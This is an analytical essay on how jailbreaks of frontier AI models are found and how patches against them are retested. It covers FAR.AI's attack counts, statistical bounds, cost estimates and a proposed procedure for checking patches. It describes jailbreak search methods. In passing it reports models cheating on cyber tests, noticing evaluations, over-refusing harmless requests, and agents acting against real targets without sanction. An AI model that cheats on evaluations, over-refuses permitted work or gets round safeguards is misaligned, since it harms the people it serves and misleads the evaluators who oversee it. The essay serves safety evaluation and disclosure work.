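The two teams also tested different builds. AISI attacked GPT-5.6 before the launch, while FAR.AI tested it after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. That work may have stopped some of FAR.AI's attacks. FAR.AI had also tested ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in 2025, so OpenAI had a year to learn from those tests, and its safeguards may be particularly good against the kinds of attack FAR.AI tends to use.

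Both results can be right. If someone tries 1,000 prompts from a very large set and none of them jailbreaks the model, then few prompts in that set work. An expert who can see how the safeguards work may still find a jailbreak quickly.

### What zero out of 1,000 rules out

Suppose a share p of all the attacks that FAR.AI's program could assemble would be universal against a given model. If the program draws n attacks independently, the chance that none of them is universal is

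(1 − p)^n.

The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The rule of three gives a quick estimate: if all n attacks fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by n. That limit is about 0.3% for 1,000 attacks and 0.6% for 500.

Random attacks were universal 6.3% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even at the upper limit of 0.3%, universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 21 times rarer than for Grok 4.5 and six times rarer than for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

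FAR.AI's publicly known techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, so even with a limit of 0.3%, the 1,000 failures can't rule out 300,000 working combinations. The true number may well be zero, and if it isn't, most of the jailbreaks would probably be close variants of one another.

The 0.6% limit for the expert-guided attacks is less reliable, because the formula assumes random draws and the red-teamer chose these attacks deliberately. At best, the limit applies to further attacks the same person would have built under the same rules, since another expert might favour different techniques. Combining the two sets to claim a 0.2% limit for all 1,500 attacks would also be a mistake, because that figure would describe a mixture of random and expert choices that no real attacker uses.

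Neither limit covers adaptive attacks. An attacker who learns from each refusal isn't drawing from FAR.AI's pool, so even a million failed random attacks would give no statistical limit on that attacker's chance of success.

### The $14,200 estimate

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It therefore spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This calculation would mean dividing by zero for models where FAR.AI found none. For those models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* instead gives a lower bound, saying that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000.

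By the rule of three, a search that finds no jailbreak is still compatible with an average of up to three successes per search of that size. The average cost of a jailbreak could therefore be as low as a third of the amount spent. The $14,200 figure is not the amount FAR.AI spent without success. If it were, the average cost could be as low as about $4,700, and the claim would be about three times too strong.

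The technical appendix shows that FAR.AI had already made this correction. Its formula estimates the cost of working through the pool and divides it by about three when there are no successes. The $14,200 is the result, so dividing it by three again would apply the correction twice.

Another problem is that the bound doesn't change with two terms in the formula, the price of each query and the number of queries an attacker needs. Query prices differ between models, but the bound is $14,200 wherever FAR.AI found no jailbreak, including in biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also compare an attacker who first screens each candidate on eight requests with one who runs the full test of 103 requests every time. Screening makes a jailbreak roughly five to 11 times cheaper to find for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200 with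 or without it.

This is hard to reconcile with the formula. If $14,200 is the bound for an attacker who doesn't screen, and screening saved as much as it does on the weaker models, the bound for an attacker who screens would be between $1,300 and $3,100. The two models would still be much harder to break than Grok 4.5, but the exact dollar figure deserves little weight.

The bound also applies to the average cost, although the appendix describes it as the least an attacker will have to spend. Some attackers will get lucky and spend less than the average. If the average cost of finding a jailbreak at random were exactly $14,200, someone who spent $1,420 would have about a 10% chance of finding one.

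The dollar figures also need to be compared with care, because FAR.AI calculates them in two ways. The launch post gives $24 as the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5, while the appendix gives $206 for the same model and domain. The lower figure appears to be a simple average that counts near-duplicates as separate finds. The appendix counts near-duplicates largely as one find and adds the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

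### What the result says about GPT-5.5

In the week of 29 June, FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. OpenAI had released the model about two months earlier with a repair that AISI hadn't been able to verify.

The result is mildly reassuring about the public API, since a serious fault there would have made it easier for some of the 1,500 attacks to succeed. FAR.AI tested the version customers could buy, so its result doesn't depend on OpenAI supplying a correctly configured test version. However, it used the model's second-highest reasoning level, so customers on a lower setting may have had weaker protection.

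The result is almost no evidence about AISI's jailbreak, because FAR.AI used its own attacks. FAR.AI also did not test GPT-5.5 with its old safeguards, so the 1,500 attacks that failed in June might have failed before the repair too. If so, the repair does not explain their failure.

Suppose FAR.AI had a 98% chance of finding no jailbreak if OpenAI had closed the earlier one, and a 95% chance if it was still open. Someone who thought it was 50% likely to be closed should raise that to only about 51% after FAR.AI found none. These numbers are invented, but the two chances are probably close because FAR.AI's attacks had little to do with the weakness AISI had found.

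### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

For Grok, FAR.AI did test two versions, attacking Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and the newer Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. Ten of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

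Ten successes in 500 is a rate of 2%. If that rate had held and the attacks were independent, the chance of finding none the second time would have been about one in 24,000. The attacks aren't independent, because they share many techniques, but Grok's handling of biology almost certainly changed.

The size of the change is less clear. An attack counts as universal if it works on at least 54 of the 72 biology requests (75%), so the ten attacks may have stopped working altogether or may now fall just below that threshold. The grader also performed worst in biology, where it missed a third of the successful attacks in the hand-checked sample. At that rate, even an attack that worked on every request would score only about 67% on average. The ten successes against Grok 4.3 show that some attacks could reach the threshold anyway, but the count of zero for Grok 4.5 may leave out some that are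 still dangerous.

Another FAR.AI measurement may explain why biology is different. The table shows how often each company's API rejected harmful requests that used no jailbreak, before the model began to answer. Each figure averages the rates for technical and openly harmful requests.

| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
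| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each had a strong outer filter for biology and little or none for most other subjects. Biology was the only domain in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. Google and xAI evidently know how to build such a filter but hadn't applied one as strong to most other subjects.

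An outer filter can't fully explain the results, however. GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected only 1% of the chemical requests at this stage, and FAR.AI still found no universal chemical jailbreak for it. OpenAI's refusal training and later checks must have stopped those attacks. Grok 4.5's API, by contrast, rejected 39% of the chemical requests, yet by the appendix's estimate chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to jailbreak it, at $102.

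Gleave gives two reasons for the uneven protection. Companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and safeguards take about a year of work to get ready for customers. Safe requests are also easier to separate from dangerous ones in biology. In chemistry, for example, international conventions openly list the main weapons, and much of the knowledge needed to make them has ordinary industrial uses.

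xAI may not have set out to repair the ten biology jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 is a new model, and the improvement may have come from its training or from a filter that xAI was adding anyway. Either way, a customer who heard only that Grok 4.5 was safer in biology could easily have assumed it was safer in general, but by FAR.AI's count it was no better in any other domain.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

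Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer has to protect a model well enough that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get dangerous help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues this is modest, because the attacks are easy to find and other developers already use publicly described defences that stop them. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the standard. FAR.AI suggests governments could require it when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

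Timm and colleagues write that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model", because the standard leaves out many attacks, including all adaptive ones, and other kinds of harm. They consider a failure much more informative, since it shows that cheap, well-known methods are enough to break the model. They are right to treat the two results differently, because one reliable jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and a different attacker might still find one after 1,500 attacks have failed.

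FAR.AI's test measures whether a model gives detailed, relevant help, but it doesn't check whether the help is accurate or would make an attack more likely to succeed. Some of the 448 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 may therefore produce confident instructions that don't work. Timm and colleagues doubt that accounting for this would change the models' ranking, because their results are so far apart. They plan to measure accuracy in later versions of the test.

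Future passes may also mean less than the first ones. FAR.AI says developers could use its method to generate millions of attacks and train their safeguards on them, and it will share the unredacted report with developers who ask for it. This training should make models safer against common techniques. But a model trained on the 67 techniques in the test will probably pass it even if its safeguards are no better against other attacks. FAR.AI intends to revise the standard as attacks change, and testing such a model on techniques its developer hasn't yet seen would be more informative.

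## How the check of a patch can fail, and what a sound check needs

Outsiders found most of the jailbreaks in the six cases from 2025 and 2026, but nearly everything the public knows about the repairs comes from the developers.

| Case | Who found the jailbreak | Effort | Setting | Who retested | Configuration retested | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 demonstration | Four winners, one with a universal jailbreak | About 3,700 hours across all participants | Chat | No reported rerun of the winning jailbreaks | Later builds faced new attacks instead | Anthropic's totals for each build |
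| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | AISI and others | Repeated rounds from May 2025 | Chat and agent | AISI | A series of test builds | OpenAI's summary, without results for each jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Six hours | Chat and agent | AISI tried | A misconfigured version | Four sentences in OpenAI's system card |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's researchers | Not published | Code review and repair | Anthropic, with a broader test by CAISI | New classifier (Anthropic), old and new safeguards (CAISI) | "Over 99%" blocked, with no number of attempts |
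| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Often within hours | Long agentic tasks | AISI attacked the earlier repairs, with no reported outside check of the final ones | Test builds before launch | One paragraph, without success rates |
| Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI | 1,500 prepared attacks | Chat with fixed scripts | FAR.AI | Public API | FAR.AI's counts and methods |

Only FAR.AI reran its own attacks on a product that customers could buy and published the counts. The product was xAI's, and xAI may not have been trying to patch anything. AISI's retests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were more thorough, but only OpenAI's summary of them is public.

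### Testing the wrong system

A tester usually reaches the safeguards through a connection that the developer sets up for the test. If one setting differs from what customers get, the retest can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. This may have happened with GPT-5.5, where a configuration issue stopped AISI from verifying the patch.

Settings can also change between two tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI requires vetted security researchers to turn on an extra account protection, and those who don't will return to default access. An attack that worked from a researcher's account in July could fail in August only because the account had returned to default access.

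A later update, such as retraining or a looser filter, can bring an old weakness back. OpenAI recorded a similar setback with prompt injection when it tested known attacks hidden in material from connected apps. The failure rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 3.7% for GPT-5.5. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, but the example shows that a newer model can be worse at resisting attacks its developer already knows about.

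A model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. A patch verified in April may therefore work differently in July.

### Testing a weaker attack

A patch is more likely to pass a rerun of the reported text than to pass any other test, because the developer probably built the patch from that text. For example, Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 covers only the technique in Amazon's report.

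A retest in chat can miss a jailbreak that worked in an agent. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked in multi-turn agentic tasks, but FAR.AI later tested the model only with chat messages and fixed scripts.

Even an agentic retest can mislead if it gives the agent too few tokens. AISI found in 2026 that an agent appears more or less capable depending on its compute limit. In AISI's GPT-5.5 tests, performance kept improving up to the limits of 50 million tokens for narrow cyber tasks and 100 million for simulated networks. If a retest uses a much lower limit, a jailbroken agent may run out of tokens before finishing, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the safeguards stopped it.

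The retesters may also be less skilled than the people who found the jailbreak. Anthropic's bounty participants, for example, found no universal jailbreak in a build that outside experts broke. Suppose the original finder needs six hours on average to break the patched system and a weaker tester needs 30, with success equally likely at any moment. In a ten-hour retest, the original finder would find nothing about 19% of the time, and the weaker tester about 72% of the time. A clean result from the weaker tester is therefore poor evidence that the patch works.

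### Counting the wrong thing

Refusals are easy to count, but a user who is refused may still get the task done by retrying or using another model. For example, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifier blocks, so a tester who counts blocks could call the patch a success even if the user got the same help. OpenAI avoided this problem with its own GPT-5.6 jailbreak by counting the CyberGym tasks an attacker could finish.

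Counting finished tasks can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. If a model gets the answer through a fault in the test, the tester may record a successful attack when the model never attacked the target. AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of samples from its agentic cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

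A patch can also stop attacks by blocking legitimate work. OpenAI scored several models, without their outer monitors, on biology requests. The table converts three models' scores into error rates.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to severe requests | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe answers to dual-use requests | 4.5% | 7.4% | 8.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 30.4% | 8.3% | 1.1% |

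GPT-5.4 looks safest on the harmful requests, but it refused almost a third of the harmless ones. If a patch made GPT-5.6 Sol behave like GPT-5.4, the model would give about a third fewer unsafe answers to severe requests but refuse about 28 times as many harmless requests. A developer who reported only the drop in unsafe answers could present this as a clear improvement.

### When only the developer can run the test

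OpenAI found the GPT-5.6 jailbreak itself, and its own tests before and after the patch showed the success rate falling to zero. The result may be accurate, but OpenAI hasn't released the jailbreak, so no outsider can repeat the test to look for mistakes. If OpenAI misunderstood why the jailbreak worked, it could easily make the same mistake when designing the patch and when choosing how to test it.

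### What zero out of 20 leaves open

Suppose a jailbreak succeeded on 20 of 20 requests before a patch and on none of the 20 afterwards. The patch clearly had an effect. But with the same 95% limit that applies to FAR.AI's zero counts, the true success rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139,

or about 14%. If an attacker can make ten independent tries at a request, the chance that at least one succeeds is then

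1 − (1 − 0.139)^10 ≈ 0.78.

A score of zero out of 20 is compatible with an attacker getting help on 78% of requests within ten tries. The 78% figure is close to the worst case, and the true rate may well be zero, but the tester would need to see many more failed attacks to rule out a dangerous rate.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of success within ten tries at that rate |
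|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The 78% figure is based on the assumption that every request has the same chance of success on every try. If the jailbreak instead always worked on 14% of requests and never on the rest, retrying wouldn't help, but an attacker whose request was among the 14% would get help every time.

One attempt at each of 20 requests can't distinguish these possibilities. A tester with 300 attempts could try 300 different requests once each to cover more of the subject, or the original 20 requests 15 times each to learn more about retries. Trying 100 requests three times each is a reasonable compromise. However the tester divides the attempts, the result applies only to the wording tested.

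### Building a sound check

AISI's general guidance for testing safeguards, *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work and plan regular reassessments. Developers then decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. In May 2025 it published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which includes an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

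This guidance covers a developer's safeguards as a whole, so checking a single patch needs more specific steps. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that a flaw report include the system, timestamps, a way to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. It also recommends measuring how often the bad output appears. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, wants prepared attacks to run automatically after updates to models, prompts and agents.

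The seven steps below combine these recommendations with lessons from the six cases.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Record the configuration | Stanford CRFM for the system and time, with the full list of settings inferred |
| 2. Confirm that the attack still works on the old build in the same test setup | Inferred, though OpenAI measured a starting rate for its own jailbreak |
| 3. Run the attack on the new build | OpenAI's practice |
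| 4. Add unseen variants and full agent tasks | OpenAI's practice, with the need to hide variants from the developer inferred |
| 5. Measure harm to legitimate use | Practice at OpenAI and Scale AI |
| 6. Have the finder repeat the test | Inferred from AISI's advice to use third parties |
| 7. Rerun the check after each change | AISI for regular reassessment, Wang for linking it to changes |

The record in step 1 should include everything that could affect the result: the model version, reasoning level, monitors, policies, thresholds, product, account access and any weaker model that answers blocked requests. Developers will want to keep some of these settings secret. Instead of disclosing those settings, they could give the tester a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes when any setting does, and show that the servers customers use have the same fingerprint.

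*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a related method that uses protected hardware to prove that a particular guardrail ran, but not that the guardrail works. The method also requires an open-source guardrail, which a dishonest developer could study and learn to jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't want to publish their monitors, so they would need a different version.

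An attack's failure on the new build is little evidence that the patch works unless the same attack worked reliably on the old build. Suppose an attack succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts on the old build and in none of 20 on the new one. Even if the patch did nothing, two successes placed at random among the 40 attempts would both fall on the old build about 24% of the time.

Using the same setup for both builds also helps if a model can detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being evaluated. A model that detects a test might refuse more often than it would in ordinary use, but the comparison will still be useful if this effect is about equal in both builds.

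The tester should attack the complete safeguard stack on the new build, because results for separate layers can be misleading. On OpenAI's hard cyber test set, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system scored 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on answers. If both checks covered the same cases and missed them independently, the system would catch about 95% of them. The overall score was only 80.6%, which suggests that both checks tend to miss the same cases.

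Variants are most informative when the developer hasn't seen them, and trying many is usually better than repeating a few. Suppose one variant in ten still works, and succeeds on half of its attempts. A tester who makes 300 attempts with a single blocked wording will never discover this. Trying 60 random variants five times each would produce at least one success 99.8% of the time.

Testing random variants is an easy way to start. Timm and colleagues found that random and expert-guided attacks ranked the weak points of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. But some techniques in the random attacks reduced the success rate. Testing random variants can therefore show where the safeguards are weak but underestimate how weak they are, so an expert still has to try the most promising variants.

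The agent tasks should have the same tools, length and computing limits as the original attack, and the tester has to decide in advance what happens after a refusal. Someone also needs to read the agent's transcript, since the final score may not show cheating or partial help. In 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source tool for following an agent's work through its transcript.

These tests need strong containment because a jailbroken agent with hacking tools could act against targets outside the test. AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and on 1 October it described changes to make its evaluations more secure.

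To measure harm to legitimate use, the tester should send both builds harmless requests that closely resemble the attack. For cyber, these could include types of work that OpenAI's outside advisers suggested, such as reproducing crashes and checking software patches in environments the user is authorised to test. Questions about cooking or history would be of little use, because a cyber patch is unlikely to change the answers.

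Whoever found the jailbreak should then repeat the test, because they know which parts of the attack mattered and can adapt them. They may also want to show that their discovery is still important, so it's best if someone else grades the answers under rules both sides have accepted.

Repeating all of this after every small change would be expensive. A developer could rerun known jailbreaks automatically after each change and bring outsiders back after major ones. Testers would need to keep adding new variants, though, because developers will gradually train their systems against the known jailbreaks.

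### Vassilev's proof and the cost of a bypass

Even a sound check covers only the attacks that somebody tries. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, claims to prove in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns true statements that a formal system can't prove. Vassilev starts with a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. For any number n, there are only finitely many computer programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are therefore infinitely many blocked prompts that no program that short can output.

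Suppose a checker could prove that no program shorter than n bits outputs a particular blocked prompt. A programmer could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this kind, then outputs the prompt. This program needs some fixed code plus about log₂ n bits to store n, which is only 20 bits when n is a million. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits, but it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement about any blocked prompt when n is that large.

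Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but he asserts this without deriving it. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block a harmful prompt without proving anything about program length. By Vassilev's own definition, the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof.

The conclusion also requires that the system remain useful, because a system that refuses every prompt has only one rule and nobody can jailbreak it.

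*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a form of this trade-off for guardrails that decide whether to let a program run. For broad classes of dangerous programs, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) adds that checking becomes possible in principle if each program has a time limit. But a checker that is always right must spend almost the whole time limit on some programs, which may make it impractical.

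These limits apply only to perfect guarantees, and none of them gives the cost of finding a bypass. Vassilev's conclusion applies equally to Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks at about $58 each, and to Claude Fable 5, for which it found none. The conclusion therefore can't show how much harder a patch has made it to find the next jailbreak, if at all.

Vassilev accepts that his proof gives attackers no recipe. In a June 2026 NIST announcement, he recommended constant red-teaming, continuous updates and quick recovery from successful attacks. He aims to make finding new exploits too expensive for attackers. This is good advice whether or not the proof holds, because AISI's experts have broken every system they have tried.

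He also warned that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually soon exploits it in other systems that share it. An attacker might therefore put more effort into finding a weakness than a single target would justify.

### Reporting jailbreaks and publishing retests

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws in their systems and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. The peer-reviewed version, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, repeats the 36% figure.

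Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have suggested principles for bounty and disclosure programmes that deal specifically with safeguard bypasses, according to Professional Security. They drew partly on AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan contest in which people attacked AI agents.

*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail". One unresolved problem it raises is who is responsible for a vulnerability. If a jailbreak works on models from three companies, each company can patch its own model, but nobody is clearly responsible for checking all three. This is a good reason to change existing processes, but it doesn't show that adapting them can't work.

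Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company, set a deadline for repairs and publish how long they took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't list retesting among its functions, but the clearinghouse would need a way to decide when a repair was finished. University researchers took a first step in July 2026 by releasing a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

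Confidentiality agreements can prevent someone who found a jailbreak from publishing a retest of its fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the rules of Anthropic's bounty program on biological and other weapons, which forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. A participant who found that a supposedly fixed jailbreak still worked would need Anthropic's permission to publish that result.

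Developers may also have legal reasons to avoid keeping records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that documented risks could help plaintiffs prove that a developer was negligent. A record of a failed retest could be especially damaging.

techUK (2024) reported that AISI, a government tester, would keep the details of its methods secret to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results. AISI also didn't intend its evaluations to certify systems as safe. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes posts on tests of GPT-5.5's cyber capabilities and of GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, but none devoted to retesting a patched jailbreak.

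Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, and publishing all the test variants would let developers train against them. OpenAI says its internal report on GPT-5.6's safeguards contains details that attackers might find useful. But testers could still publish the dates, the configuration's fingerprint, the testing organisation's name and a table like this one, which uses invented results.

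| Test | Old build | New build |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts with the reported jailbreak | 285 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Variants that worked | 41 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Agent tasks completed with the jailbreak | 12 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 of 1,000 | 14 of 1,000 |

Customers could see from this that the patch had stopped the reported jailbreak but not all of its variants. They could also see that the agent test was small, since 15 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 18%. Attackers would learn that two variants still worked, but not which ones. If that seemed too risky, the tester could delay publication until the developer had dealt with those variants.

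### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged steps that could make such checks easier. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to match this commitment.

With enough access, an embedded evaluator could compare the test configuration with the one customers use, keep old builds available and rerun known jailbreaks after each change. Such an evaluator might have noticed the problem with AISI's version of GPT-5.5 in time to replace it before the launch. Outside access has some precedent, since AISI has red-teamed the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

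Access alone doesn't make someone good at finding jailbreaks, so companies would still need specialists like those at AISI. Evaluators who work closely with a company may also come to share its assumptions, especially if the company pays them or can end the arrangement.

For checking patches, the most important terms of an evaluator's access are whether they can test the public system without asking permission and whether they can publish a failed retest. If the company can veto publication, an embedded evaluator may help it fix more jailbreaks, but the public will have to take the company's word that the fixes work.
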